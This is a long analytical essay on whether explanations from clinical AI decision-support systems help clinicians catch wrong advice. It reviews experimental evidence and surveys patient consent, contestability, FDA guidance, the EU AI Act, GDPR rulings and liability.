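Whether a clinician feels informed, trusts the system and follows its advice has little to do with whether she can reconstruct a prediction. A stock list of reasons could achieve all three without helping her predict the model's output or notice when it was wrong. Asking her to predict the output tests reconstruction directly, while asking her to tell right advice from wrong tests whether she can use what she has reconstructed. The result of the second test also depends on other things. She may reject bad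 advice simply because she knows medicine, or understand exactly why the model gave 70% and still be misled by a swapped blood sample.

Few studies directly test whether explanations help people predict an AI's answers. In *GANterfactual*, people looked at chest X-rays with explanations, predicted the AI's answer, whether or not it was right, and described what they thought the AI relied on when it predicted pneumonia. The researchers checked whether these descriptions mentioned lung opacity, the feature that distinguished the AI's training images from one another. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the 118 participants understood the AI significantly better with counterfactual images, in which software changes an X-ray just enough to reverse the AI's answer, than with LIME or another kind of heat map. However, the participants were not medical experts.

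Questionnaires can't replace such tests, even when they ask people whether they judge a system well. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who believed their trust matched an AI system's performance also relied on it more. As Rehman points out, the survey measured only what people believed, so someone who trusted a poor system completely could have given the same answers.

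### How persuasion can pass for better judgment

Even a rise in clinicians' accuracy doesn't prove that an explanation improved their judgment. Suppose clinicians must follow or reject each piece of advice, and one of the two choices is correct. Without explanations, they follow 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. Explanations then make all advice more persuasive, raising both rates by 15 percentage points, to 85% and 65%.

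| Advice that is right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 of 100 | 66 | 75 |
| 50 of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 of 100 | 54 | 45 |

In every row, clinicians are no better at telling right advice from wrong when they see explanations. Only the share of correct advice, which the researchers set, determines whether the explanations appear to help, do nothing or do harm.

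*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in general, had a result close to the top row. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%). The paper counts this as an improvement in appropriate reliance but warns against reading it as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

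The same pattern can be stronger with written advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), when answers came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted more of the correct ones but resisted far fewer of the wrong ones.

An experiment can therefore show whether explanations help clinicians judge predictions only if it includes some wrong advice and reports results for correct and wrong advice separately.

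### Two experiments from 2023

The best-known experiment with wrong AI advice is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

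Each clinician first saw two cases without AI. They then saw six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

| | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
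| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero, so they may not have helped at all. This is especially discouraging because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly highlighted that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees the bones highlighted in colour still has to work out what the model found there and why it shouldn't matter.

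Some later writers claim more than these results support. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop while arguing that explanations can impair people's ability to detect errors. But the biased predictions caused that drop, and clinicians who saw them without explanations did slightly worse than those who saw them with explanations. The experiment shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from biased predictions, but it doesn't show that explanations caused harm.

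*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested 86 intensive care doctors on treating patients with sepsis, using dosing decisions that have no agreed right answer. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For different patients, they saw the medical data alone, the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of the five most important inputs.

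The AI suggestion changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with the data alone, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. Doctors who called the explanations useful followed the explained advice no more closely than the other doctors.

This experiment shows whether doctors followed advice, but not whether they could recognise bad advice, because nobody could say which doses were wrong. Doctors also couldn't have used the explanation to reconstruct the recommendation. The AI had sorted patients into 750 groups and attached a dose to each. The explanation gave the five inputs on which the patient came closest to the group's average, which showed why the system had put the patient in that group but not why people in the group should get that dose.

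Nagendran and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations improved the accuracy of physicians who didn't specialize in reading chest X-rays, but not of those who did. According to the paper's title, the AI advice was correct. Following it more often was bound to improve accuracy, so the result can't show that the non-specialists had become better at judging the advice.

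### Newer experiments

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for sometimes incorrect AI advice about chest X-rays. One kind drew a box around the suspicious area, and the other showed similar images from earlier cases (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). The researchers called these "local" and "global" respectively, although both explain a single prediction.

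The kind of explanation affected how well physicians diagnosed the images, but there was no evidence that it affected their confidence or how useful they found the AI. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), which summarises the experiment, radiologists were more accurate when the explanation used boxes. But physicians also trusted advice with boxes more, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment compared two kinds of explanation with each other, so it doesn't show whether either was better than none.

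Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They did this for 65 images, first without help, then with a model's estimates, and then with explanations as well. The model was a prototype network of the kind Rudin proposes, and the explanations showed the closest matches from its training images.

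The participants' average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the estimates and 14.3 days with the explanations. The last improvement was not significant. With explanations, six participants improved by up to 7.1 days and four got worse by up to 4.6 days. Neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, unlike in the intensive care experiment, so self-reports are sometimes informative.

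The model's errors in this experiment occurred naturally rather than being planted, and they averaged 9.4 days. Nicolson and colleagues judged each response by whether the model was closer to the truth than the participant's first guess. If a foetus is 210 days old and the model estimates 205, a sonographer who first guessed 190 should move towards the model, but one who guessed 208 should not. By this standard, participants responded appropriately to 65.8% of the images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference.

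The measure doesn't require a cutoff for how close an estimate must be to count as correct. But someone who automatically moved towards the model would score well whenever the model was usually better, as it was here, so a higher score needn't mean that participants were better at telling good predictions from bad ones. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the small improvement.

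The strongest controlled evidence on heat maps that Ud Din and colleagues report is also disappointing. When 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, or about seven more correct readings out of 875. When the explanations led surgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. In another experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, some with incorrect AI suggestions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance on the AI.

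Explanations may have no effect in real use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an emergency department gave 45 physicians AI readings of chest X-rays with Grad-CAM heat maps. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The unexplained alerts in Copenhagen had a similar result, so an explanation doesn't necessarily make clinicians pay attention.

### What the reviews found

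Studies disagree on whether explanations improve performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that tested this. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In an earlier version of the review, only five of all the studies covered had measured performance, decisions and attitudes together. Without all three measures, it is hard to tell why performance changed.

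Ud Din and colleagues' review of imaging is more revealing because it separates the outcomes:

| Outcome | Studies that tested it explicitly | Studies that found a benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding, often self-rated | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Perceived clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes, and the results were worst on this question. Two of the six found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Six studies are too few for a firm conclusion, but they don't support the idea that popular explanations also help prevent mistakes. The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged about 60% of them to be at high risk of bias.

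Both studies that found a safety benefit were designed to make clinicians reconsider their judgments. One showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other showed ten readers evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing cases makes clinicians deliberate, whereas they can look at a heat map passively.

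That is plausible, but the evidence that examples work better than heat maps is weaker than the review implies. The review's most rigorous study in favour of examples is the one with 118 people who weren't clinicians. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, physicians did better with boxes than with similar cases.

A high rate of following wrong advice can also be misleading, because clinicians may make the same mistakes unaided. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians used SHAP and two other kinds of explanation to decide whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time even on cases where its classification was deliberately wrong.

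In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised experiment from 2026, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, physicians still made the same diagnosis as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). The difference was not statistically significant. Attributing all 29 matches to the AI would therefore blame it for many errors that physicians would have made anyway.

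*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a better result from a clinician study that deliberately varied whether recommendations were correct. Explanations improved overall performance, which the study defined as agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But if most of the advice is right, explanations can raise this score just by persuading clinicians to agree, as the invented table shows.

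### Why explanations may fail to help

Clinicians may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and pay little attention to its content, in which case the explanation would not help them notice mistakes. Nagendran and colleagues cite a non-medical experiment in which people moved further towards AI advice when it came with an explanation, and just as far when the explanation was poor. In a later experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, the same team tracked the gaze of 19 intensive care physicians treating simulated patients, with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

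Too much detail in an explanation can also make clinicians less accurate. In a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, researchers gradually added detail to the AI's answer, first a confidence score, then a map of the tumour, then a more elaborate map with confidence levels. Diagnostic accuracy fell below its level with the answer alone, and clinicians found the fuller explanations harder to understand. Explanations also reduced accuracy when the AI's prediction was wrong.

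But the problem may be how explanations present information more than how much they contain. Lago and colleagues describe a non-medical experiment in which people took 140% longer to process a complicated diagram of a model's reasoning than an ordinary heat map. When the researchers made the diagram interactive, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%.

A mismatch with clinical reasoning could have a similar effect. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring parts of the foetus and checking the results against a growth chart. Nicolson and colleagues instead showed them patches of images that "looked like" patches of other images. None of the participants had used heat maps for image analysis before. One found the comparisons very confusing. Another lost interest in the algorithm's estimates and stopped looking at them, and that person's average error grew by 4.4 days.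 In the intensive care experiment, several doctors said the inputs on the list didn't make physiological sense.

Three small studies of prostate MRI give some support for explaining predictions in clinical terms. In one, radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, and in another, such maps did not help them find lesions better. In the third, seven radiologists did better with an interactive explanation based on clinical concepts. However, an explanation that sounds like a colleague's reasoning is easier to accept whether or not the prediction is right. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, radiologists most trusted the explanation closest to their own reasoning, although it also took more mental effort.

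An explanation helps mainly when it lets the user check the answer, according to research outside medicine that Rehman cites. I think this is the most convincing account in the literature.

When the AI in the PET-CT study marked individual lesions, radiologists could judge whether each one was real, so they caught some local errors. But the marks gave them no way to check how the AI had got from the lesions to a stage.

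A risk score is harder to check than an image. A doctor can confirm that a patient's lactate is high, but that doesn't tell her whether the risk is 50% or 20%, and confirming the reason may make her too confident in the prediction. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* concludes that developers should build systems whose outputs people can verify instead of adding explanations. That is sound advice where verification is possible, but clinicians usually can't verify a forecast when they receive it, so they would still need some other way to decide when to doubt it.

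Expertise also matters, because a reader needs prior knowledge to check an explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin disease in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But in another skin disease study, which Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice.

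### Poor explanations, short training and artificial cases

Defenders of explainability can reply that these experiments tested bad explanations on unprepared people in unrealistic conditions, and much of this is true. Most of the imaging studies used attribution methods, some of which score poorly on technical tests of fidelity. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their list of inputs was a basic kind of explanation, and that a written case doesn't let clinicians watch how a patient responds to treatment. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to rely on a system.

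The reply doesn't support the claim that explanations help, however. If short, artificial experiments can't show that explanations fail, most of the favourable results are also in doubt, because they come from the same kind of experiment. The reply also doesn't fully account for Jabbour and colleagues' result, since those explanations did point to the fault. Busy clinicians may not have been able to use the explanations in that form, which better design or training might fix. Hildt's 2025 assessment that data on the effects of explainability are scarce still holds for the effects that matter most.

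A decisive experiment would need to separate the content of an explanation from its mere presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, shows one way to do this. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the inputs and their contributions to produce false explanations of the recommended insulin dose, and didn't tell the clinicians. A larger trial could randomly assign clinicians to four groups:

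- no AI;
- AI advice alone;
- AI advice with an explanation that has passed tests of fidelity;
- AI advice with a shuffled explanation that looks the same.

In a study of explanations, all the clinicians who receive them should have enough training and practice to use them. The model's advice should be wrong about as often as in real use, and for a variety of reasons. An explanation could reveal that a model relies on which X-ray machine was used, but not that a laboratory swapped two samples, so combining the results for such errors would hide a real benefit. Researchers should also ask clinicians to predict what the model would do if one input changed. The answers would show whether clinicians missed mistakes because they didn't understand the model or because they couldn't use that understanding.

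Such a trial would have to be much larger than most so far. Suppose a good explanation raises the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject from 40% to 50%. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten and each clinician reviews 50 cases, each will see only five wrong recommendations, so each group needs about 77 clinicians. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

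If clinicians shown true explanations rejected more wrong advice than those shown shuffled ones, and accepted at least as much correct advice, the content of the explanations would have improved their judgment. If both groups followed the AI more often than clinicians who saw the advice alone, whether it was right or wrong, the explanations would only have made the advice more persuasive.

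## Consent, challenge and legal duties to explain

A patient may have to consent to a treatment that software recommended, judge whether the software optimizes for the outcome she wants, or dispute a decision the software influenced. She needs different information for each.

### What a patient must know to consent

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary permission for a medical procedure after someone has explained its nature and risks. Amann and colleagues compare AI-based decision support with an MRI scan. The patient doesn't need every detail, but she has to know the core principles and especially the risks. They think a physician should at least be able to explain the system's inputs and outputs, and how it learned from examples to turn one into the other.

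A doctor can do this even for a black box. For the invented neural network, she could say that it uses the patient's breathing, lactate and age to estimate the risk of needing intensive care, and that it learned to do this from past patients' records. Both statements are true for every patient, so neither explains why this patient's estimate is 50%.

A patient consents to a treatment rather than to the prediction behind it. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation because a model estimates that the patient has a 30% risk of a burst artery within a year. She needs to know that figure, how reliable it is for people like her, the dangers of the operation and the alternatives. She may also ask why her risk is so high, in case she could lower it without surgery. Even a perfect explanation of the model might not answer that, because she is asking what causes the risk.

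Amann and colleagues reported in 2020 that there was no ethical consensus on whether doctors must disclose the use of an opaque system. They warned that a patient who finds out later may justifiably demand an explanation that her doctor can't give. But doctors don't normally list every calculator and laboratory instrument behind their advice. Disclosure seems most important when the doctor couldn't defend the recommendation without the software, because the patient would otherwise think she was relying on the doctor's judgment.

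Consent to treatment is separate from permission to use data. European law lets hospitals process health data without separate consent when they need the data for diagnosis or treatment. Amann and colleagues therefore describe the law too strictly when they write that it allows the processing of personal health data only with the individual's consent.

### Longer life or less suffering

Amann and colleagues argue that a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering than about survival has to understand which variables matter in an AI system before she can judge, with her doctor's help, whether its goals match hers.

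An invented example suggests that she needs something else. Treatment A gives a patient an expected 14 months of life, six of them with severe side effects. Treatment B gives her 10 months, one of them with severe side effects. The software ranks treatments by this score:

score = months of life − w × months with severe side effects

The developers chose the weight w. If w is 0, only survival counts, and A scores 14 to B's 10. If w is 1, B scores 9 to A's 8. The recommendation changes from A to B at w = 0.8.

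To check the software's goals, the patient needs the forecasts for both treatments and the value of w. A list of important variables wouldn't reveal w, since tumour size and age could top the list whatever the value of w. For this check, she doesn't need to know why the model forecasts 14 months. Better still, the software could leave out the score and show her the forecasts, so she could apply her own priorities. Amann and colleagues support a similar idea, "value-flexible" AI, which offers the patient different options.

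The problem is harder if developers trained the software to copy doctors' past choices. In that case nobody chose w, and the supplier may not know how heavily the software weights longer life. Someone could estimate this by running the software on many invented patients with gradually worse side effects and noting when the recommendation changes. This would explain the system's general priorities but wouldn't explain an individual patient's forecast.

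### Challenging a decision

*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* describes Ploug and Holm's account of "contestability", in which patients have a right to contest a decision and to demand the explanations they need to do so. These explanations cover how the system uses personal data, its risk of bias, its performance, and how far it was involved in the decision.

Suppose that at 02:00 a coordinator gave the last intensive care bed to another patient instead of the 80-year-old whose lactate result arrived late, partly because the system put her risk at 18%. She collapsed at 02:30, and her family want to challenge the decision.

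| Subject | Facts about the system | Facts about this case | Does the family need the reasons for the 18%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data | which data it uses | the values it had at 02:00 | only to learn whether the missing lactate mattered |
| Bias | its accuracy for different groups | which groups she belongs to | sometimes |
| Performance | its error rates and where people tested it | whether she resembles the patients in the tests | no |
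| Involvement | its intended role | what the coordinator saw and did | no |

The stored inputs would show that the lactate result was missing, and rerunning the model with the true value gives 50%. This is the family's best argument, and it depends on an account of the individual prediction.

Rerunning the formula with one input changed can show how that input affected the result, but it can miss bias. For a younger patient with the same signs, the formula gives 12%, so the actual patient's age raised her predicted risk and, if anything, helped her claim to the bed. The commercial cost score that underrated the needs of Black patients didn't use race as an input. Changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score, so only a comparison between groups could reveal the bias.

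The family can't prove the prediction wrong just by pointing to the collapse, because about 18% of patients with that score are expected to need intensive care. Performance figures could show that the system is unreliable for patients over 75, which would be a reason to challenge its use, but the figures can't show that it made a mistake about her.

Explaining the AI's involvement means explaining how the decision was made, not how the model works. The reasons for the 18% score are central if the score settled the matter, but irrelevant if the coordinator had chosen the other patient before looking at it. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* notes that patients want to know how AI affected the decision in their own case. That answer has to come from the staff and from records of what they saw.

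A hospital could therefore answer most questions on Ploug and Holm's four subjects without explaining any individual prediction. The family would then be well equipped to argue that the hospital shouldn't use the system, but less able to show that the system was wrong about this patient.

### The American test: reviewing the basis

US federal law gives suppliers a reason to explain their decision support software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must display, analyse or print medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

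A supplier can still sell software that fails the test, but must follow the rules for devices. The test doesn't give patients a right to an explanation. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients or their carers is a device, however good its explanations are.

FDA issued its current guidance on the test on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. It isn't binding, and suppliers may find other ways to meet the law. To satisfy the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that they provide:

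- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of how developers built and validated it, including the data and study results, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

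The last item would have helped when the lactate result was late. A coordinator who saw "no lactate result" beside the 18% would have known the estimate was incomplete, even without knowing how the formula used lactate.

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and are more prone to automation bias. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts staff, and software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen measurements. The test doesn't separate explainable systems from black boxes. A ward alert based on the invented formula would probably be a device, although anyone can read its three weights. Software that ranks treatments for a chronic disease can fall outside device regulation if it provides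 enough background.

The 2022 guidance excluded urgent uses under both the third and fourth criteria. FDA has now dropped this limit from the third, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed. FDA has not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

Software that predicts longer-term risks is now more likely to avoid enforcement of FDA's device rules. In 2022, FDA treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output that failed the third criterion. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of FDA's examples, software predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood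 pressure and a blood test. FDA would still treat the same software as a device if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. According to Covington, suppliers still don't know how to decide whether only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

### How the guidance on algorithm logic changed

In 2022, FDA recommended that suppliers summarise "the logic or methods" behind their software's recommendations. In 2026, it changed this to a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the users and their setting, with the logic or methods only an example of what a supplier could include. FDA also used to call for plain-language background on the inputs, the algorithm's logic or methods, the datasets and the validation. The corresponding sentence now refers to background on "underlying sources".

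The change makes it easier for a supplier to describe its software in general terms, for instance as a machine learning model trained on hospital records. The FDA presents the change as a matter of usability and wants suppliers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading clinicians. That aim is reasonable, but a general description won't help a doctor who suspects her patient is an exception.

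FDA still says that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The software fails the fourth criterion partly because clinicians can't find out which key variables influenced its recommendations. The supplier also describes the inputs and the data inadequately, so the example doesn't show whether leaving out the key variables would be enough on its own to fail the criterion.

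The "basis" of a recommendation can also mean the evidence for it rather than how the software reached it. In one of FDA's examples of software that passes its test, the software ranks cancer drugs and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A doctor can read those studies and reach her own conclusion. But a language model could cite the same studies for a recommendation it reached some other way. That explanation would fail the reconstruction definition, but it is unclear whether it would pass FDA's test. As Covington notes, the guidance doesn't address how newer AI products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria.

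FDA's recommendations thus come closer to requiring a justification than a reconstruction. They also go beyond the definition of reconstruction by including validation results, which a person doesn't need to work out why a model gave 50%. The recommendations will matter more after December 28, when the separate federal requirement to disclose source attributes ends.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on both suppliers and hospitals, but its main requirements cover only "high-risk" systems. A clinical system can be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that requires an outside body's assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes classifying emergency calls, dispatching ambulances and triaging emergency patients.

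Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, mainly to help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act sets minimum log contents for some biometric systems but not for clinical ones, so a clinical system's log could meet the general requirement without enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct a prediction. Suppliers and hospitals must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. After that, a hospital could lawfully delete its logs before an investigator asks for them.

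Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its "deployer", here the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations, known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The phrase "where applicable" seems to allow a system that can't explain individual predictions, provided the hospital can still interpret them. A well-documented black box with reliable probabilities might meet that requirement.

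Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Human oversight is a different requirement from explainability. A hospital that forbade its staff to override a prediction would undermine their oversight even if every prediction came with a perfect explanation.

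### Which patients have a right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from a hospital if the hospital bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

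But the right in Article 86 applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, so it doesn't cover a system that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. If triage software placed a patient too far down the queue in an emergency department, that patient could use the right, but the 80-year-old on the ward probably couldn't, even if the hospital used the same kind of model and the consequences were just as serious. Annex III also appears to cover the Copenhagen software, which classifies emergency calls.

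There is no obvious medical reason for this difference. The list covers areas such as employment, credit and public services, where people often have to contest an institution's decision, while device law focuses on whether products are safe. Both concerns apply when a patient is refused an intensive care bed, because the patient may need to contest the decision and any software used to make it should be safe.

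Even where Article 86 applies, it doesn't clearly entitle the patient to a reconstruction of the prediction. A hospital might explain that the software suggested a low priority, that a nurse confirmed it, and that the main reasons for the decision were a steady pulse and mild pain. The patient still couldn't be sure why the software suggested a low priority, but would learn what role it played and why the hospital acted as it did, which an explanation of the model alone would leave out.

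### The 2026 changes and the new dates

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, which gives these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
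| Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The duties on logging, information and oversight have all been postponed. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and neither Cooley nor Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists it among the changes, so its original date of August 2, 2026 seems to stand. But the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so a hospital could argue that patients can't use the Article 86 right before then.

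Medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and device law. The European Parliament had proposed moving all the product laws, including those for medical devices, into a section of the Act where most of its requirements don't apply directly, but Cuatrecasas reports that the final text did this only for machinery. However, the European Commission can now limit particular duties under the Act where device law already provides equivalent protection. If it limited the information duties, what hospitals learn about a model would depend more on device law.

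The European Union also exempts some older systems from the new duties. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties until the design changes significantly, when it must comply in full. This could discourage suppliers from improving older models, and the rule doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a significant change. Cooley gives a separate deadline of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may affect some public hospitals.

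A triage program that is also a medical device can belong to both groups. Under the amending regulation, its supplier should then follow the assessment procedure in device law. Annex III would still list its use, so patients should keep their right to an explanation.

### Data-protection rights and the C-203/22 judgment

European patients have other rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. A patient can ask a hospital for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. This would normally include a risk score in her record and any stored inputs, but a copy of the score doesn't explain it.

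Article 15 of the GDPR goes further by letting a person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that is based *solely* on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice clarified this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment rated the customer's creditworthiness too low.

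The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

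The judgment comes closest of all these rules to the reconstruction definition. A printout of the neural network's 10,400 weights would not satisfy the judgment, but the statement "With normal lactate, the predicted risk would have been 18% instead of 50%" might, if the hospital had rerun the model to check it.

The Court also held that a company can't refuse an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same approach would suit cases where a supplier keeps a clinical formula secret.

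The main obstacle for patients is the word "solely", since a CDSS is supposed to leave the decision to a clinician. In the earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A hospital whose staff almost always follow a triage score might be in a similar position. But both cases concerned credit, so it is unclear how much independent judgment a clinician must exercise before this right no longer applies.

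A patient's right to learn the logic behind a prediction is strongest when nobody reviewed the prediction and weakest when a doctor reviewed it and agreed. Yet a doctor who agrees with a prediction she can't assess may give the patient very little extra protection.

### Four possible answers from a supplier

The table compares four things a supplier might offer to explain the neural network's 50%. It shows how each would probably fare under the reconstruction definition, the FDA's fourth criterion (for a non-urgent use) and the standard in C-203/22 (for a fully automated decision).

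| What the supplier provides | Reconstruction | FDA's criterion | C-203/22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,400 weights | no | no | no |
| A stock list of plausible reasons | no | unclear | no |
| "With normal lactate, 18%", from a rerun | partly | not by itself | possibly |
| Training data, validation results and error rates | no | not by itself | no |

The stock list fails under C-203/22 because it doesn't describe what the system did. FDA's position is less certain. Its mammogram example refers to variables that "influenced the recommendations", which implies that the reasons must be true, but neither FDA nor the AI Act's articles on information and oversight expressly recommend testing an explanation's fidelity. A supplier could therefore show clinicians a misleading heat map in good faith. Regulators could close this gap by requiring suppliers who provide explanations to report how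 they tested them.

### Liability

When a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the clinician, the hospital or the supplier was at fault. Amann and colleagues reported in 2020 that US law was unclear on how far doctors must disclose the use of AI. They also cited Hacker and colleagues' argument that contract and tort law will probably make explainability necessary in practice, because doctors may have to use certain tools to avoid malpractice claims.

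Courts have yet to settle several basic questions:

- whether a doctor acts reasonably if she follows an accurate system that she can't explain;
- whether she is negligent if she overrides a prediction that turns out to be right;
- whether a patient can claim damages because nobody told her about the system.

An explanation could help either side. Suppose the screen showed that the 50% prediction depended mainly on lactate, and the doctor already knew that the laboratory might have swapped the samples. She would find it harder to defend relying on the prediction than if the screen had shown no explanation. If the screen had given a false reason, she could argue that the supplier misled her.

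A 2024 EU directive on product liability may put more pressure on suppliers. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Courts will be able to order a supplier to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove her case, a court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once she shows that this is likely. The supplier can try to rebut the presumption, but would have trouble doing so if it couldn't reconstruct its system's prediction.
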